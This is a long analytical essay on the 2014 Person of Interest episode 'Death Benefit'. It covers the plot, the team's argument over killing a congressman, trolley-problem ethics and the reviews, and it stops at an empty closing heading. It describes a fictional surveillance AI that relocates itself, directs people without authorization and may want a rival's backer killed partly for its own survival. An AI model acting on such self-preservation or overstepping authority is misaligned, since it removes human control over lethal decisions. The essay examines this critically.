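# "Death Benefit" (2014): the Person of Interest episode in which an AI appears to ask for a killing

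## The Machine, its numbers and its rival before the episode

"Death Benefit" is the twentieth episode of the third season of *Person of Interest*, an American television drama about an artificial intelligence that predicts murders. Erik Mountain and Lucas O'Connor wrote the episode, Richard J. Lewis directed it, and CBS first broadcast it on 15 April 2014. The AI's builder meant it to save lives, but in this episode it gives his small team the name of a congressman, and the team comes to believe it wants him dead. The quarrel over the congressman depends on much of what happened in the sixty-four earlier episodes.

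Jonathan Nolan, who created the series, had worked on the screenplay of the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, and *Person of Interest* began as something close to a vigilante crime show. A name came up each week and two men tried to prevent a killing. PopMatters, in *This Is the Next World*, treats the AI of those early episodes as a gimmick for getting stories started. But Nolan says "The show has always been about AI" in Gizmodo's *Person of Interest's Creators Had to Fight for the Show to Include A.I.*, an interview from shortly after the third season ended in May 2014. He recalled that early in development someone asked whether the writers ever had to explain where the names came from, and that his fellow executive producer Greg Plageman answered firmly that viewers needed to understand the show was about AI. The article attributes the question to executives who wanted to leave out the source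 of the names altogether, though Nolan's quoted words identify only "someone". Nolan was speaking just after AI had taken over the plot, but the first episode partly supports his account, because the hero explains the machine in it at some length.

### What a number leaves out

Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive software billionaire, built the Machine for the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It searches phone calls, e-mail, camera footage, financial transactions and other data for signs that someone is planning violence. It mostly misses killings in the heat of the moment. Finch had wanted to prevent the next mass attack, but the Machine detected all sorts of crimes, so he taught it to sort them into two lists, as he tells his new employee in the pilot (transcript at the Person of Interest Wiki, *Pilot*). Events that would cause massive loss of life were relevant,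 and went to the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI. Everything else was irrelevant, and the Machine erased it every night at midnight. Finch's team works from the irrelevant list, which it gets through a back door in the system.

The back door provides only a Social Security number, the nine-digit identifier that the US government assigns to citizens and many other residents. It comes without a description of the crime, a date or the name of anyone else involved. The person it identifies may be about to die or about to kill. Finch's team misjudged this in its first case, when the number belonged to Diane Hansen, a prosecutor with an excellent conviction record and plenty of enemies. The team spent most of the episode protecting her, but she turned out to lead a group of corrupt policemen and had ordered the murder of a colleague.

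According to the Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, the system works out whether a person is likely to be a victim or a perpetrator. In "Nothing to Hide", an earlier third-season episode that Mountain also wrote, it rates one man on both counts, using such factors as how easily an attacker could find him and his own motive and capability. The Machine never sends the team its assessment, so when Finch and his colleagues try to work out what a number means, they are reconstructing a judgement that it has probably already made.

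In the first episode, Finch's reason for this arrangement is secrecy: if anyone noticed the back door he would lose it, so "nine digits, that's all we get". He gives a moral reason later, in "4C". Nolan gave a third, political reason in an interview before that episode, Smithsonian magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* (2013). He admitted that the bare number was a good way to start a drama, but said the writers had also asked how anyone could build such a system conscientiously and be sure that nobody used it "to eliminate political rivals". The simplest solution seemed to be a black box that takes in everything and lets out only the answer. Nolan's example is awkward for "Death Benefit", in which the box gives out the number of a serving politician.

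Finch also tells his employee in the pilot that the information is "incomplete, but it's never wrong". The second season undermined that claim. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company, had a virus planted that fed the Machine false data, and several people died because their numbers came late or not at all. The Machine had recovered from the attack by 2014, but anyone who proposes to kill because of a number still has to consider that outsiders once corrupted its source.

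### Finch, Reese, Shaw and Root

Finch did not always care about the irrelevant list. The series tells this history in flashbacks, which the Person of Interest Wiki's *Harold Finch* summarizes. His business partner, Nathan Ingram, objected to letting ordinary victims die, and Finch replied that they had built the Machine to save "everyone" and not "someone". Ingram then secretly added the back door. In the pilot, Finch says he built the back door himself, which is one of several half-truths he tells at that stage. Finch discovered it in September 2010 and shut it off just as Ingram's own number was coming up, which neither man noticed. A bomb killed Ingram about two weeks later, and Finch reopened the back door and took over his friend's work.

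That early answer to Ingram leans towards consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. It implies that killing one person is right when that is the only way to prevent many other deaths and nothing worse follows. A moral constraint is a rule against doing something, such as killing, even when breaking the rule would have better results. Consequentialism and a constraint against killing hardly ever conflict in an ordinary rescue, since saving a stranger improves the outcome and usually doesn't require killing anyone. Most people who accept the constraint also allow force against an attacker, which may be why Finch tolerates an employee who, in the pilot, shoots a corrupt detective holding a gun to a hostage's head.

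That employee is John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former CIA officer whom the government believes dead. "I don't particularly like killing people, but I'm very good at it," he tells another policeman in the pilot. Jessica, the woman Reese loved, had died while he was on the other side of the world, and Finch recruited him by offering "a chance to be there in time". Reese, then, regrets the deaths he failed to prevent at least as much as the deaths he caused.

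Joss Carter (Taraji P. Henson), a New York detective, had begun by hunting Reese and became one of his closest allies. In the third season, in November 2013, she was murdered by Patrick Simmons, an officer in a criminal ring inside the police department. The next episode opened with her funeral, after which the Machine sent Finch Simmons's number, according to MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: The Devil's Share* (2025). Many people in the city wanted Simmons dead, and Finch came to fear that a member of his own team would go too far. Five months before "Death Benefit", the Machine had therefore already sent the number of a man whose likely killers included the people who received it. They took the number as a warning, like most others, and nobody supposed that the Machine was asking for the killing.

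Sameen Shaw (Sarah Shahi) was an assassin for the Intelligence Support Activity (ISA), one of the agencies that supplied staff to Northern Lights, the secret government programme built around the Machine. Its agents knew the source of their targets only as "Research", according to TV Tropes' entry on the programme. Shaw killed people on the relevant list for years without knowing that a computer had picked them. She joined Finch after her superiors tried to kill her. Her career shows that a relevant number often led the government to send an agent to kill the person the Machine had identified.

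Root (Amy Acker), whose real name is Samantha Groves, is a hacker and former contract killer who once kidnapped Finch to reach the Machine. Unlike the others, she hears from the Machine directly. Gizmodo's *The Machine Speaks on Person of Interest*, a recap from January 2014, describes it freeing her from Finch's library, where he was holding her prisoner, and helping her aim at a squad of government gunmen so that Finch and Shaw could escape. Root sees the Machine as close to a god, while the rest of the team usually receives only nine-digit numbers from it over a payphone. Finch can sometimes get a brief response by speaking to a camera, but his colleagues cannot question the Machine freely until he rebuilds it in the fifth season.

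### The exchange in "4C"

Reese left the team after Carter's death. In "4C", the season's thirteenth episode, which CBS broadcast on 14 January 2014, he tries to fly to Istanbul and finds that the Machine has rerouted him through Rome. Owen Matthews, the creator of an online drug market, is on the same flight, and several teams of assassins are after him. At the end of the episode, Finch meets Reese at a café in Rome and answers his complaint that the Machine tells them too little.

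In the quotation on the Person of Interest Wiki's *4C* page, Finch says that he made the Machine opaque on purpose. It gives only numbers because he wants "a human element" to "remain in determining something so critical as someone's fate". He adds that people have free will, which brings great responsibility and sometimes great loss, and that he misses Carter too. Switzer (2025), in *Person of Interest (season 3)*, quotes the central lines in the same words. The wiki page's plot summary strengthens this into a wish to put people's fates in the hands of other people *rather than* an AI. Finch says only that a human element has to remain, so the Machine may still have a view of its own, and he doesn't specify how much weight a person should give it. TV Tropes' *Season 3, Episode 13* reads the speech as foreshadowing "Death Benefit", where Finch gets the kind of choice he had asked to keep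 and does not want it.

The plot of "4C" tests Finch's design harder than he admits in his speech. The government had also received Matthews's number. The ISA had been skimming thirty per cent from his drug market and feared exposure if he testified, so its officers took the number as a warning about an embarrassing witness and sent a man to kill him. The Machine had foreseen that a drug cartel would crash the airliner to get at Matthews, and its on-screen estimate for a mass-casualty event reached 94.5 per cent. The right response was to protect Matthews and everyone else on board. Finch had left that judgement to people, and experienced professionals got it wrong.

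### Northern Lights, Decima and Samaritan in April 2014

In the episode before "Death Benefit", the government cut its link to the Machine. On 1 April 2014, in "Most Likely To...", a violent anti-surveillance group called Vigilance (which, a later episode reveals, Decima's director secretly controls) leaked the existence of Northern Lights to the press. Some plot summaries say the group exposed the Machine itself, but TV Tropes' *Season 3, Episode 19* specifies that the leak concerned the programme, not the computer behind it. The official in charge, known only as Control, ordered a shutdown. In the closing shots, the Machine's display reads "Primary Operations Compromised" and a large amount of data goes to Root. Doux Reviews (2014) reasonably asked how Control could switch off a system that had already moved itself out of the government's reach. It seems she couldn't. According to the Person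 of Interest Wiki, the government only cut its own link and believed that it had shut the Machine down. The Machine kept working and assigned the relevant numbers to Root, under the label "Tertiary Operations".

Finch's side therefore has both lists in April 2014 and very few people to deal with them. It also has no agency to decide what happens to the person behind a relevant number. When Shaw worked for the government, others had decided that before she arrived.

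Decima is trying to sell a replacement for the Machine. Samaritan is a second surveillance AI, which Arthur Claypool, a university classmate of Finch's, built for the government in a parallel project. Finch says in an episode from January 2014 that Congress closed the project in 2005. Decima, under its director John Greer (John Nolan), now has the system but cannot make much use of it yet. Samaritan needs the NSA's surveillance feeds and, after the Northern Lights scandal, allies in Congress to give it legal cover. Greer approaches Senator Ross Garrison for one part of this and has already made a deal with a congressman for another.

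Greer's sales pitch to Garrison is the episode's clearest statement of how the two systems differ. In the dialogue quoted in the Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*, he says Northern Lights worked but was "compromised by the ethics of its creator". Officials could receive a number from the Machine, but they could not give it a name and ask where to find that person. Samaritan, he says, "not only listens but obeys", and will find anyone at any time for whoever asks. Finch calls the Machine "a shield that protects lives". In the synopsis in MetaFilter's *Person of Interest: Death Benefit* (2025), he also warns Reese that Samaritan has none of the safeguards he built into the Machine, and thinks they would both be dead if it were already running.

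"Shield" is a generous word, though. The relevant list had led assassins to people's doors for years, and the Machine had relocated itself, taken on Root as its agent and put Reese on a plane without asking anyone. Nolan told Gizmodo that the truth about the two AIs would be "a lot more complicated" than a good AI against an evil one. In *Executive Producers Jonah Nolan and Greg Plageman Talk Person of Interest* (Press and Appearances, 2013), six months before "Death Benefit", he described the Machine as a character probably far smarter than people and said there was no reason to think its plan would work out just as it wanted.

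## How the team concludes that a congressman must die, and how each member argues

The number that takes Finch to Washington belongs to Roger McCourt (John Heard), an Illinois congressman in his sixth term. McCourt heads the House Rules Committee, which controls when and whether bills move forward. One passage in the Person of Interest Wiki puts him on the Senate Rules Committee, but that must be a mistake, since a congressman cannot sit on it. McCourt is also an outspoken opponent of government surveillance, so Finch reasonably guesses that Decima needs a law passed and is going to kill McCourt because he is in the way.

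### From a number to a killing

To get close to McCourt, Reese fires several shots near him in the street so that the congressman gets a Secret Service detail, then steals the identity of one of its agents. Several false alarms follow. An angry union leader confronts McCourt, who calms him with news of a bigger contract later in the year. A shabbily dressed man heads for his restaurant table, but McCourt has a standing offer to buy dinner for any homeless person who joins him. The sounds of a struggle in his office turn out to be McCourt and his aide having sex. His wife knows about his affairs and doesn't mind. Finch searches his background and finds no enemies.

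The only people following McCourt work for Decima, which seems to confirm the guess. They expose Reese as an impostor and shoot at him, and he drives off with the congressman. After another gunfight, Shaw arrives with a car, and the team takes McCourt and a captured Decima operative named Carlson to an empty house in the suburbs. There the team learns that the guess was wrong. Finch finds orders to protect McCourt on Carlson's phone, and Carlson says that only Reese and Finch have come after the congressman. Finch then checks McCourt's stock portfolio, sees that he has made a lot of money in two weeks, and threatens to report him to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. McCourt confesses that Decima asked him to fast-track surveillance legislation in its favour and gave him insider stock tips in return. He had only ever objected to surveillance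 by the government, which he doesn't trust.

Reese says McCourt "is the victim", and when Finch asks who is threatening McCourt, Reese answers "Us". He concludes that the Machine gave them McCourt's number because it wants them to kill him.

That conclusion goes further than the facts in front of him. The team may well be a danger to McCourt even if the Machine doesn't want him dead. The Machine has sent only a number and never states an order, and none of the detailed synopses mentions Finch asking it what it means. The team had earlier taken Simmons's number as a warning, even though its own members were among his likely killers.

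Reese does have some grounds for his conclusion, though. Many people were already hunting Simmons, but nobody was hunting McCourt, and Reese and Finch went near him only because they received his number. If the Machine had wanted him to stay alive, it could have sent nothing. But a number may also belong to a perpetrator, and the team usually stops perpetrators without killing them. Person of Interest Wiki's *Other Numbers*, a list of the people whose numbers came up, labels McCourt "Perpetrator", which contradicts Reese's own line. On that reading, the Machine identified a man whose actions would lead to many deaths and left the team to find a way to stop him. Everything before Reese's announcement fits this reading equally well.

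Reese asks Finch whether the Machine would really give them a number to have them kill someone. In the longest synopsis on the Person of Interest Wiki, Finch admits that it is possible if the situation is bad enough, and only if sacrificing one life would save untold others. According to TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 03 E 20*, Reese also asks how many lives that would take, a question Finch has never considered. Finch's admission that the Machine might do this isn't evidence that it has, and he still says "if" in his last speech to the others. But he doesn't offer them another explanation of the number, and they argue from then on as though he had confirmed Reese's.

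### What Finch tries instead

Finch acts as if the job were to stop McCourt without killing him. McCourt has already confessed under threat of exposure, but he doesn't give up the bill. The threat was probably weak, because it came from a kidnapper hiding from the police, and an investigation into stock trades would take much longer than a fast-tracked vote.

Finch also fails to persuade McCourt. He warns that once Decima has the NSA's feeds, it can abuse them whatever McCourt intends, and that it will sell what it learns to whoever pays the most. In TV Tropes' account of the exchange, McCourt is sure that nobody will ever outbid Washington. He also expects the scandal to pass, because "people want to be protected, they just don't want to know how". Finch said the same thing to Reese in the pilot, so he can't easily dispute it.

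He then offers to match Decima's price. McCourt takes stock tips in exchange for legislation, but he turns this money down because he believes in the bill. He already agreed with Greer before the bribe, and he thinks he is giving the country a reliable surveillance system while making some money on the side.

Finch apparently never carries out his threat. He could have sent the trading records to a newspaper, and the press would have been interested so soon after the Northern Lights leak. A committee chairman would have had trouble rushing through a bill for a company that had just made him rich. The team had very little time, with police searching the neighbourhood, but this untried option is still the strongest objection to their belief that only McCourt's death will stop Samaritan.

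### Reese, Shaw and Finch

Finch returns to Reese and Shaw and says he never intended people to die because of the Machine. Reese reminds him what happened whenever the Machine gave the government a terrorist's number: "What do you think we used to do for a living?" Finch objects that McCourt is only an "opportunistic and corrupt pawn", not a terrorist. Reese replies that the threat is just as real, and that they would be sacrificing one life to save many. When Finch urges him to think about the consequences of killing McCourt, Reese answers, "There are consequences to not acting", and mentions Simmons and Joss Carter. Most of this dialogue appears on the Person of Interest Wiki.

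The reminder about the government's killings hurts Finch, whose invention had supplied the targets, but it doesn't show that those killings were right. The comparison with Carter has more emotional force than logic. Simmons murdered her himself, and Reese knows only in hindsight that killing him sooner would have saved her. McCourt, by contrast, is about to speed up a bill. Doux Reviews' *We're entering uncharted territory* (2014) quotes another of Reese's reasons, which is that he has never entirely trusted the Machine, but Finch built it and he trusts Finch. This is an odd reason to shoot McCourt, because Finch is telling him not to.

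Shaw says that six months ago she would already have shot the congressman, but since then she has "kind of gotten used to saving people". She argues that the team has managed that only by trusting the Machine, and that they should still trust it if it is saying McCourt has to go. Her argument from the Machine's track record is fairly good. The Machine has access to far more information than anyone in the house, and it would be strange to follow it for years and stop the first time it seemed to call for something terrible.

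The weak point in Shaw's argument is her "if". The Machine has a record of picking out people who are close to a violent crime, but the team has always had to decide what to do about them, and Finch and Reese got it wrong with the first number they worked on together. Shaw could trust the Machine completely and still doubt Reese's interpretation of a nine-digit number.

Finch answers that they are not assassins and that their purpose has always been to save lives. If that has changed and the Machine wants them to commit murder, he says, it is "a place I can't go", and he will leave the team. The appeal to purpose does not help him much by itself, because Reese and Shaw also want to save lives and think they can save more by killing the congressman. He needs a moral constraint that they should save as many people as they can, but never by murdering someone. His earlier remark about the pawn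 suggested a narrower rule that might allow killing terrorists, but by the end he refuses to kill under any circumstances. His refusal mainly concerns his own part in the killing, however. He pleads with Reese and threatens to leave, but no synopsis describes him physically trying to stop the others.

### Counting the lives

It is easy to turn Reese's talk of one life and many into a sum. The figures here are invented, since the episode gives none. Suppose that N people will die if Samaritan goes live, and that killing McCourt prevents this with probability p. Killing him then saves pN lives on average and costs one, so a bare count of lives favours killing him when

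pN > 1, which is the same as p > 1/N.

With N = 1,000, any probability above 0.1 per cent is enough. At 1 per cent, killing McCourt saves ten lives on average for the one it takes. With N = 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.001 per cent.

Finch cannot win an argument on these terms. He thinks Samaritan would be a disaster, so he would have to claim that killing McCourt, who controls the bill's path through the House, has less than one chance in a thousand of preventing it. Giving McCourt's life extra weight, because the team would be taking it deliberately, only raises the N at which killing him is justified. If his death counts as much as fifty others, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but it falls back to 0.1 per cent when N is 50,000. To oppose the killing at every value of N, Finch has to deny that saving enough people can make up for a murder.

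The calculation leaves out a good deal, though some of the omissions matter less than they seem to. Samaritan could be approved without McCourt, since another member could take over his bill and Greer is already courting a senator. This lowers p, but p would have to fall a long way to reach a tenth of one per cent. The team also ought to compare killing McCourt with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. Suppose that publishing his stock trades had a 20 per cent chance of stopping Samaritan and shooting him had a 30 per cent chance. With N = 1,000, shooting him would still prevent 100 more deaths on average, though McCourt would die.

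The effects of assassinating a legislator are more serious, because they could make p negative. Greer is selling surveillance to politicians who fear a scandal. If the impostor who kidnapped a well-known critic of surveillance then killed him, those politicians might come to fear assassins more than scandal, and buy Samaritan for protection. The murder would then cause more deaths than it prevented, and a larger N would make the outcome worse. This is the best argument from consequences that Finch could have made. He hints at it when he urges Reese to think about the consequences, but he doesn't develop it in the dialogue on record, and he could not have proved it in that house.

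Nobody there knows N or p, and if the Machine has estimated them, the team cannot inspect the estimates. Reese and Shaw infer from the number that the Machine has made some such calculation, and then that the result favored killing the congressman. This kind of guessing is dangerous because the threshold is low. On the same invented figures, the rule would probably also justify killing Senator Garrison, and it might justify killing the technician who is going to switch Samaritan on. People who sometimes misread numbers would kill many harmless officials under such a rule.

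### The trolley comparison

The wiki's episode notes identify the dilemma as the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for five people and someone can switch it to a track where it will kill one. The comparison seems to favour Reese because most people think switching is permissible, but the philosophers who developed the problem give him much less support.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram must hit either five men or one. Foot compares him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would trade one life for five, yet most people accept the driver's choice and find the judge's appalling. Foot explains the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter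 than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would be injuring one man in order to help others, as Reese would be if he killed the congressman.

McCourt's death would also be the means of saving others, as the innocent man's death is in the judge's case. Foot points out that if the man on the tram track escaped by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not jump off and "brain him with a crowbar". But if McCourt survived the first bullet, Reese would have to fire again.

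The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson found Foot's explanation incomplete. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), she replaces the driver with a bystander at a switch, who will injure nobody if he does nothing. She thinks it is still permissible for him to turn the trolley, so killing one person cannot always be worse than letting five die. In her view, this is permissible because he redirects an existing threat from five people to one, without using means that themselves violate an important right of that person. A surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient to give his organs to five others doesn't redirect a threat. Reese wouldn't either, because shooting McCourt would create a new threat to him and leave the threat from Samaritan where it was. Thomson also denies that anyone must kill one person to stop somebody else from killing five.

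A more familiar objection, that Reese would be using McCourt merely as a means, is weaker. Thomson considers a test under which an agent uses a person only if the rescue would have failed had that person vanished just beforehand. The surgeon meets this condition because he needs his patient's organs, but Reese does not, because McCourt's disappearance would have given him exactly what he wanted. By this test McCourt is an obstacle rather than a tool, though Thomson thinks the test is too simple. She also holds that some killings are wrong even though nobody uses the victim.

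Reese's best reply to both philosophers is that McCourt is helping to create the danger, while the man on the side track and the surgeon's patient have done nothing. Foot says it may matter whether a victim is uninvolved in the threatened disaster, and she does not rule out injuring one person when the balance of good and evil is extreme enough. Most people also accept killing an attacker if nothing less will save his victims. But McCourt isn't about to attack anyone. Congress would have to pass the bill, Greer would have to pick targets, and his agents would have to kill them. Any of these people could choose differently, or somebody could stop them, whereas a runaway tram will hit whoever is on its track. Foot also warns that the certainties in philosophers' examples rarely exist in real life. She mentions Dudley and Stephens, two sailors adrift without food who killed and ate their cabin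 boy and were rescued not long afterwards.

### The raid and the phone call

Reese draws his gun and goes into the study where McCourt sits. The episode then cuts to police storming the house and finding McCourt motionless on a couch. In one IMDb summary, the raiders are FBI agents with tear gas. Reese, Shaw and Finch flee through the woods under fire, and a bullet hits Shaw in the leg. For several minutes it looks as though Reese has killed the congressman.

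The team does not kill McCourt, and the summaries disagree about why. In the Person of Interest Wiki's page on McCourt, Reese considers Finch's plea and decides to leave him alive. TV Tropes credits Finch with convincing both Reese and Shaw. PopOptiq's *Person of Interest Ep. 3.20* also assumes that Reese and Shaw chose to spare McCourt, but leaves their reason open. In the A.V. Club's *Person of Interest* review, however, the strike force arrives before they have settled the argument. In Mark Watches (2017), Finch walks out before he can learn what happened, and Reese does not take the shot.

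Reese seems somewhat more likely to have chosen to spare McCourt than to have been stopped by the raid. In the wiki's long synopsis, the raid comes a few minutes after Reese enters the study, which is long enough to fire a gun, and Root later speaks of the team having spared McCourt, although she was not in the house. None of these accounts quotes Reese explaining himself, so he may have changed his mind about the killing, given way to Finch, or run out of time.

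Afterwards Garrison tells Greer that his colleagues will not accept Samaritan. Greer proposes a trial in which he gets the NSA's feeds from New York City for 24 hours and delivers a terrorist in return. McCourt then phones Garrison and promises to see the legislation quietly through the House if Garrison can handle the Senate, and Garrison agrees to the trial. The timing suggests that McCourt's support helped, though Garrison might have agreed without it. In New York, Finch stares into a surveillance camera and then disappears, leaving Reese to help the limping Shaw along the street. Greer returns to a Decima warehouse as Samaritan comes online, and has his technician use it to search for Harold Finch.

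## What critics and viewers made of it in April 2014

About 10.74 million people watched "Death Benefit" on the night, and recordings watched over the following week raised the total to 15.12 million. The previous episode had drawn 11.45 million and placed tenth in the weekly Nielsen list published by the Associated Press (2014). Only two of the season's twenty-three new episodes had a smaller audience on the night, according to TVaholics' *Ratings Review* (2014). But the drop is weak evidence that viewers disliked the episode, because the series lost about a tenth of its viewers that spring and other ten o'clock dramas were losing viewers too. When the series returned after a week of repeats, BroadwayWorld (2014) reported an early figure of 11.20 million, so the story about the congressman had evidently not driven people away.

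Reviewers liked "Death Benefit." Phil Dyess-Nugent of the A.V. Club gave it an A-, Sean McKenna of TV Fanatic gave it 4.6 out of 5, Matt Fowler of IGN gave it 9 out of 10, and Doux Reviews gave it 3.5 out of 4. Bradley Adams of SpoilerTV called it one of the best episodes the show had ever done. The reviewers agreed much less about what had happened in the suburban house, and their readers had two weeks to argue about it before the next episode.

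### Whether the team should have killed McCourt

Adams sides with Reese about McCourt, writing, "Had I been Reese, I would have killed him." His reasons are mostly Reese's own, but he adds that the Machine "knows everything". The Machine sees a great deal, but its cameras could not show what Congress, Greer and Samaritan would do later. It would have had to forecast their actions to know that McCourt had to die.

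The Machine also had a stake in McCourt's death. Razorfine's *Person of Interest* review describes him as a threat to the Machine itself. A commenter on SpoilerTV, thinking of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, asked whether the Machine has a right of self-defence, and was inclined to say yes because Samaritan endangered both the Machine and the public. But the Machine's stake makes its request for the killing harder to trust, if it made one at all. People usually discount advice from someone whose survival depends on their taking it, yet neither Reese nor Shaw raises this concern.

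In the comments under his review, Adams explained Finch's refusal by saying that, to Finch, sacrificing McCourt is as bad as thousands of people dying. Finch never says so, and he could refuse to commit murder without believing it. Another commenter gave Finch a better defence, arguing that killing Simmons earlier might have saved Carter but would have betrayed the example Finch set for the team, and that Carter had wanted the courts to deal with Simmons. Adams then asked whether Finch would have spared Simmons even if he had known that Carter would die. The commenter thought so, and added that with a warning Finch might have found a way to get Simmons arrested.

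A third contributor to the same thread defended Finch on grounds of free will, arguing that Root had given herself up to the Machine completely and that Reese and Shaw now also accepted that it knew better than they did. Only Finch still insisted that people choose for themselves, even if they chose wrongly. This describes Finch fairly, but the defence is uncomfortable because anyone Samaritan kills will suffer for Finch's mistake without having had a say in it.

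Drew Koenig of PopOptiq doesn't pick a side. He thinks Finch, Reese and Shaw all argue from moral conviction and that each option "feels wrong and right at the same time", though he allows that Finch might be right and might also come to regret it. He is harder on the Machine. In his view it thinks much as a person does, and a person in its place would also think of killing McCourt, but conscience would stop him from doing it. The Machine has no conscience and thinks only about protecting others.

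Earlier episodes give some reason to doubt this. As commenters on SpoilerTV pointed out, the Machine had told Root not to kill Hersh, a government assassin who was likely to keep hunting Finch and Reese, and had made her save a janitor. A system that only maximized the number of lives saved would have had little reason to spare Hersh. It is less clear whether the Machine's restraint amounts to a conscience or only to a rule that Finch programmed. Koenig may have meant that it lacks the feeling of conscience, even if it follows such a rule.

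Dyess-Nugent asked, without answering, how many lives would have to be in danger to justify the killing, and whether the Machine would go back in time and kill Hitler. The Hitler comparison makes Reese's case look stronger than it is, because a time traveller would know what Hitler did, while Reese has only a forecast. Adams guessed that hundreds of thousands of lives might be at stake. Fowler tried to judge the danger by Finch's reaction. He found it frightening that Finch could not rule out an order to kill, and more frightening that Finch had never imagined anything bad enough to call for one, which made Samaritan look like a possible agent of the end times. Finch's reaction is weaker evidence of Samaritan's danger than of his own worry, because he has never seen Samaritan running.

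Viewers on the discussion forum DVD Talk were less patient with Finch. In its *Person of Interest* thread, one was disappointed that the team "didn't off that guy", and another thought that by sparing a corrupt politician, "of all people", Finch might have sealed his own fate. The second viewer later raised a stronger objection. Near the end of the second season, a billionaire had a doctor poisoned with polonium. By the viewer's account, Finch traced the poison to a bottle of water and kept a sample, and Reese and the dying doctor then used the poison on the billionaire. If that is right, Finch's claim that "we are not assassins" had been false for about a year when he made it. The billionaire was already a murderer and McCourt was not, which may explain why Finch felt differently about them. But the claim would still be false, since killing the billionaire was revenge and saved nobody.

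### An order, a request or a warning

Most of these judgements assume that the Machine wanted McCourt dead. The critic at Doux Reviews writes that it "put a hit out on a Congressman", at first qualifying this with "ostensibly", but a few lines later says without qualification that the Machine is telling the team to kill a man because his non-violent actions might endanger others. The critic had come to trust the Machine profoundly and was shocked. The Person of Interest Wiki likewise refers to the Machine's "directive" to kill McCourt. Razorfine is more careful and attributes to Reese the belief that the Machine wants a killing, though it notes the irony that, after so many warnings about a second AI without Finch's rules, the Machine is the one that "comes off ordering a murder".

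One commenter on Doux Reviews wondered how much of this was the team's own interpretation. The Machine had, as always, detected a crime, identified one of the main participants and left the rest to the team. The commenter questioned whether the Machine was to blame if the team could find no way to stop the crime except killing the congressman. Another commenter agreed that the decision was the team's but thought the Machine did want McCourt dead, and had sent his number to Finch because Finch said in "4C" that a human element must remain. The undated TV Tropes entry goes a little further and reads the number as a request for Finch's permission.

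The number alone doesn't show whether the Machine was asking for a killing, so the most useful evidence is how it used the other people it could call on, especially Root. She follows its instructions, used to kill for money, and had time that week to stop a militia in Alaska and knock out a bar full of arms dealers in Miami. The Machine then sent her to St. Louis rather than Washington.

Viewers disagreed about why the Machine hadn't given the job to Root. One on DVD Talk saw a plot hole, the only part of the episode that "didn't make any sense", since Root would have had the job done already. A commenter on SpoilerTV took it as a clue that the Machine had "punted to its creator". Adams suggested instead that the Machine had got Root to regret her earlier killings and didn't want to burden her with another. The commenter replied that Root would feel no guilt about anything the Machine told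 her to do, which is probably true. But if Adams is right, the Machine takes killing seriously enough to keep it away from someone who would do it without complaint, so it is less likely to have casually ordered Reese to kill.

Root's absence is strong evidence that the Machine did not order the killing. It doesn't count against a request, because a Machine that wanted Finch's permission would also have kept Root away until it had an answer. However, nobody ever makes that request. TV Tropes says the Machine spelled out the dilemma "and all its details" for Finch, but the team got those details from Carlson's phone and McCourt's stock portfolio. In the synopsis on MetaFilter, Root receives a message in Miami that the Machine needs Shaw elsewhere, and Shaw later finds the team because Root phoned her five minutes earlier. The Machine could therefore have sent the team at the house a plain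 message through Root and Shaw, but there is no sign that it sent one about killing McCourt, either as an instruction or as a question.

That leaves the possibility that the Machine was only warning the team. Mark Watches, reviewing the episode in 2017, first says the number came up because the people who received it would very probably kill McCourt, but then says the Machine would ask the team to eliminate him. The first explanation is hard to square with the fact that the number itself had brought the team to McCourt. Shaw's rescue also counts against it. If the Machine was trying to protect McCourt from the team, it could have left him to Carlson, who had orders to guard him. Instead it sent Shaw, who helped the team keep him. However, Carlson was about to shoot Reese, so the Machine may have just been saving Reese's life.

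One reader's view that the Machine had only identified McCourt requires the fewest assumptions and is the most plausible on the evidence available in April 2014. It also fits "4C", in which, as a SpoilerTV commenter noted, the Machine never directed Reese to kill the drug-market creator on his flight. This doesn't show that the Machine hoped McCourt would live, and it may well have expected the team to kill him. Others in that thread suggested that the Machine was testing whether Finch would protect it, or that it wanted Samaritan to start so that it could find and absorb its rival, but nothing in the episode supports either idea.

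### What Shaw concluded, and whether McCourt died

The Doux Reviews critic says that Shaw, who began the season complaining about having to shoot kneecaps rather than heads, decides that contract killing for an AI is "a bridge too far". A reader replied "Pardon?" and quoted Shaw's speech, in which she concludes that they should still trust the Machine if it says McCourt has to go. The reader is right that Shaw supports the killing. She mentions her new habit of saving people so that Finch will not think she supports it merely because killing doesn't bother her.

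The mistake is easy to make because the first half of Shaw's speech sounds like the start of a refusal. Dyess-Nugent quotes only that half and calls her conflicted, which he considers the shocker of the evening. That may be a fair description of her mood, and TV Tropes also describes her as hesitant but willing to kill McCourt if necessary. Koenig correctly says that she wants McCourt dead because she thinks it is the best way to protect people later on. This matters to the scene because if Shaw had refused, Reese would have been the odd one out. Instead, she and Reese, who both have guns, outnumber Finch.

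Adams had a bolder theory that Reese did kill McCourt, and that the later scenes between Greer and Garrison at the museum were flashbacks. McCourt would then have made his phone call, and Samaritan would have gotten its trial, before Reese entered the study, so the team would have killed him a day too late. It is a neat idea, and it would make the ending much bleaker than the real one.

Within hours, Adams's readers were pointing out problems with his theory that the museum scene was a flashback. One of the officers who storm the house checks McCourt's body and gives a colleague a thumbs-up, which suggests that McCourt is alive. The series also marks its flashbacks by running a timeline backwards on the screen, and none appears before the museum scene. Adams replied that the Machine might not know the scene was a flashback, but another commenter pointed out that it monitors phone calls and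 would have heard McCourt ring Garrison. Adams admitted that he had noticed the thumbs-up on a second viewing and said he had only described how the ending looked to him the first time. The dialogue also weakens his theory, since McCourt tells Finch in the house that he is not calling off the deal, as though he still had something to deliver.

### Complaints about the plot

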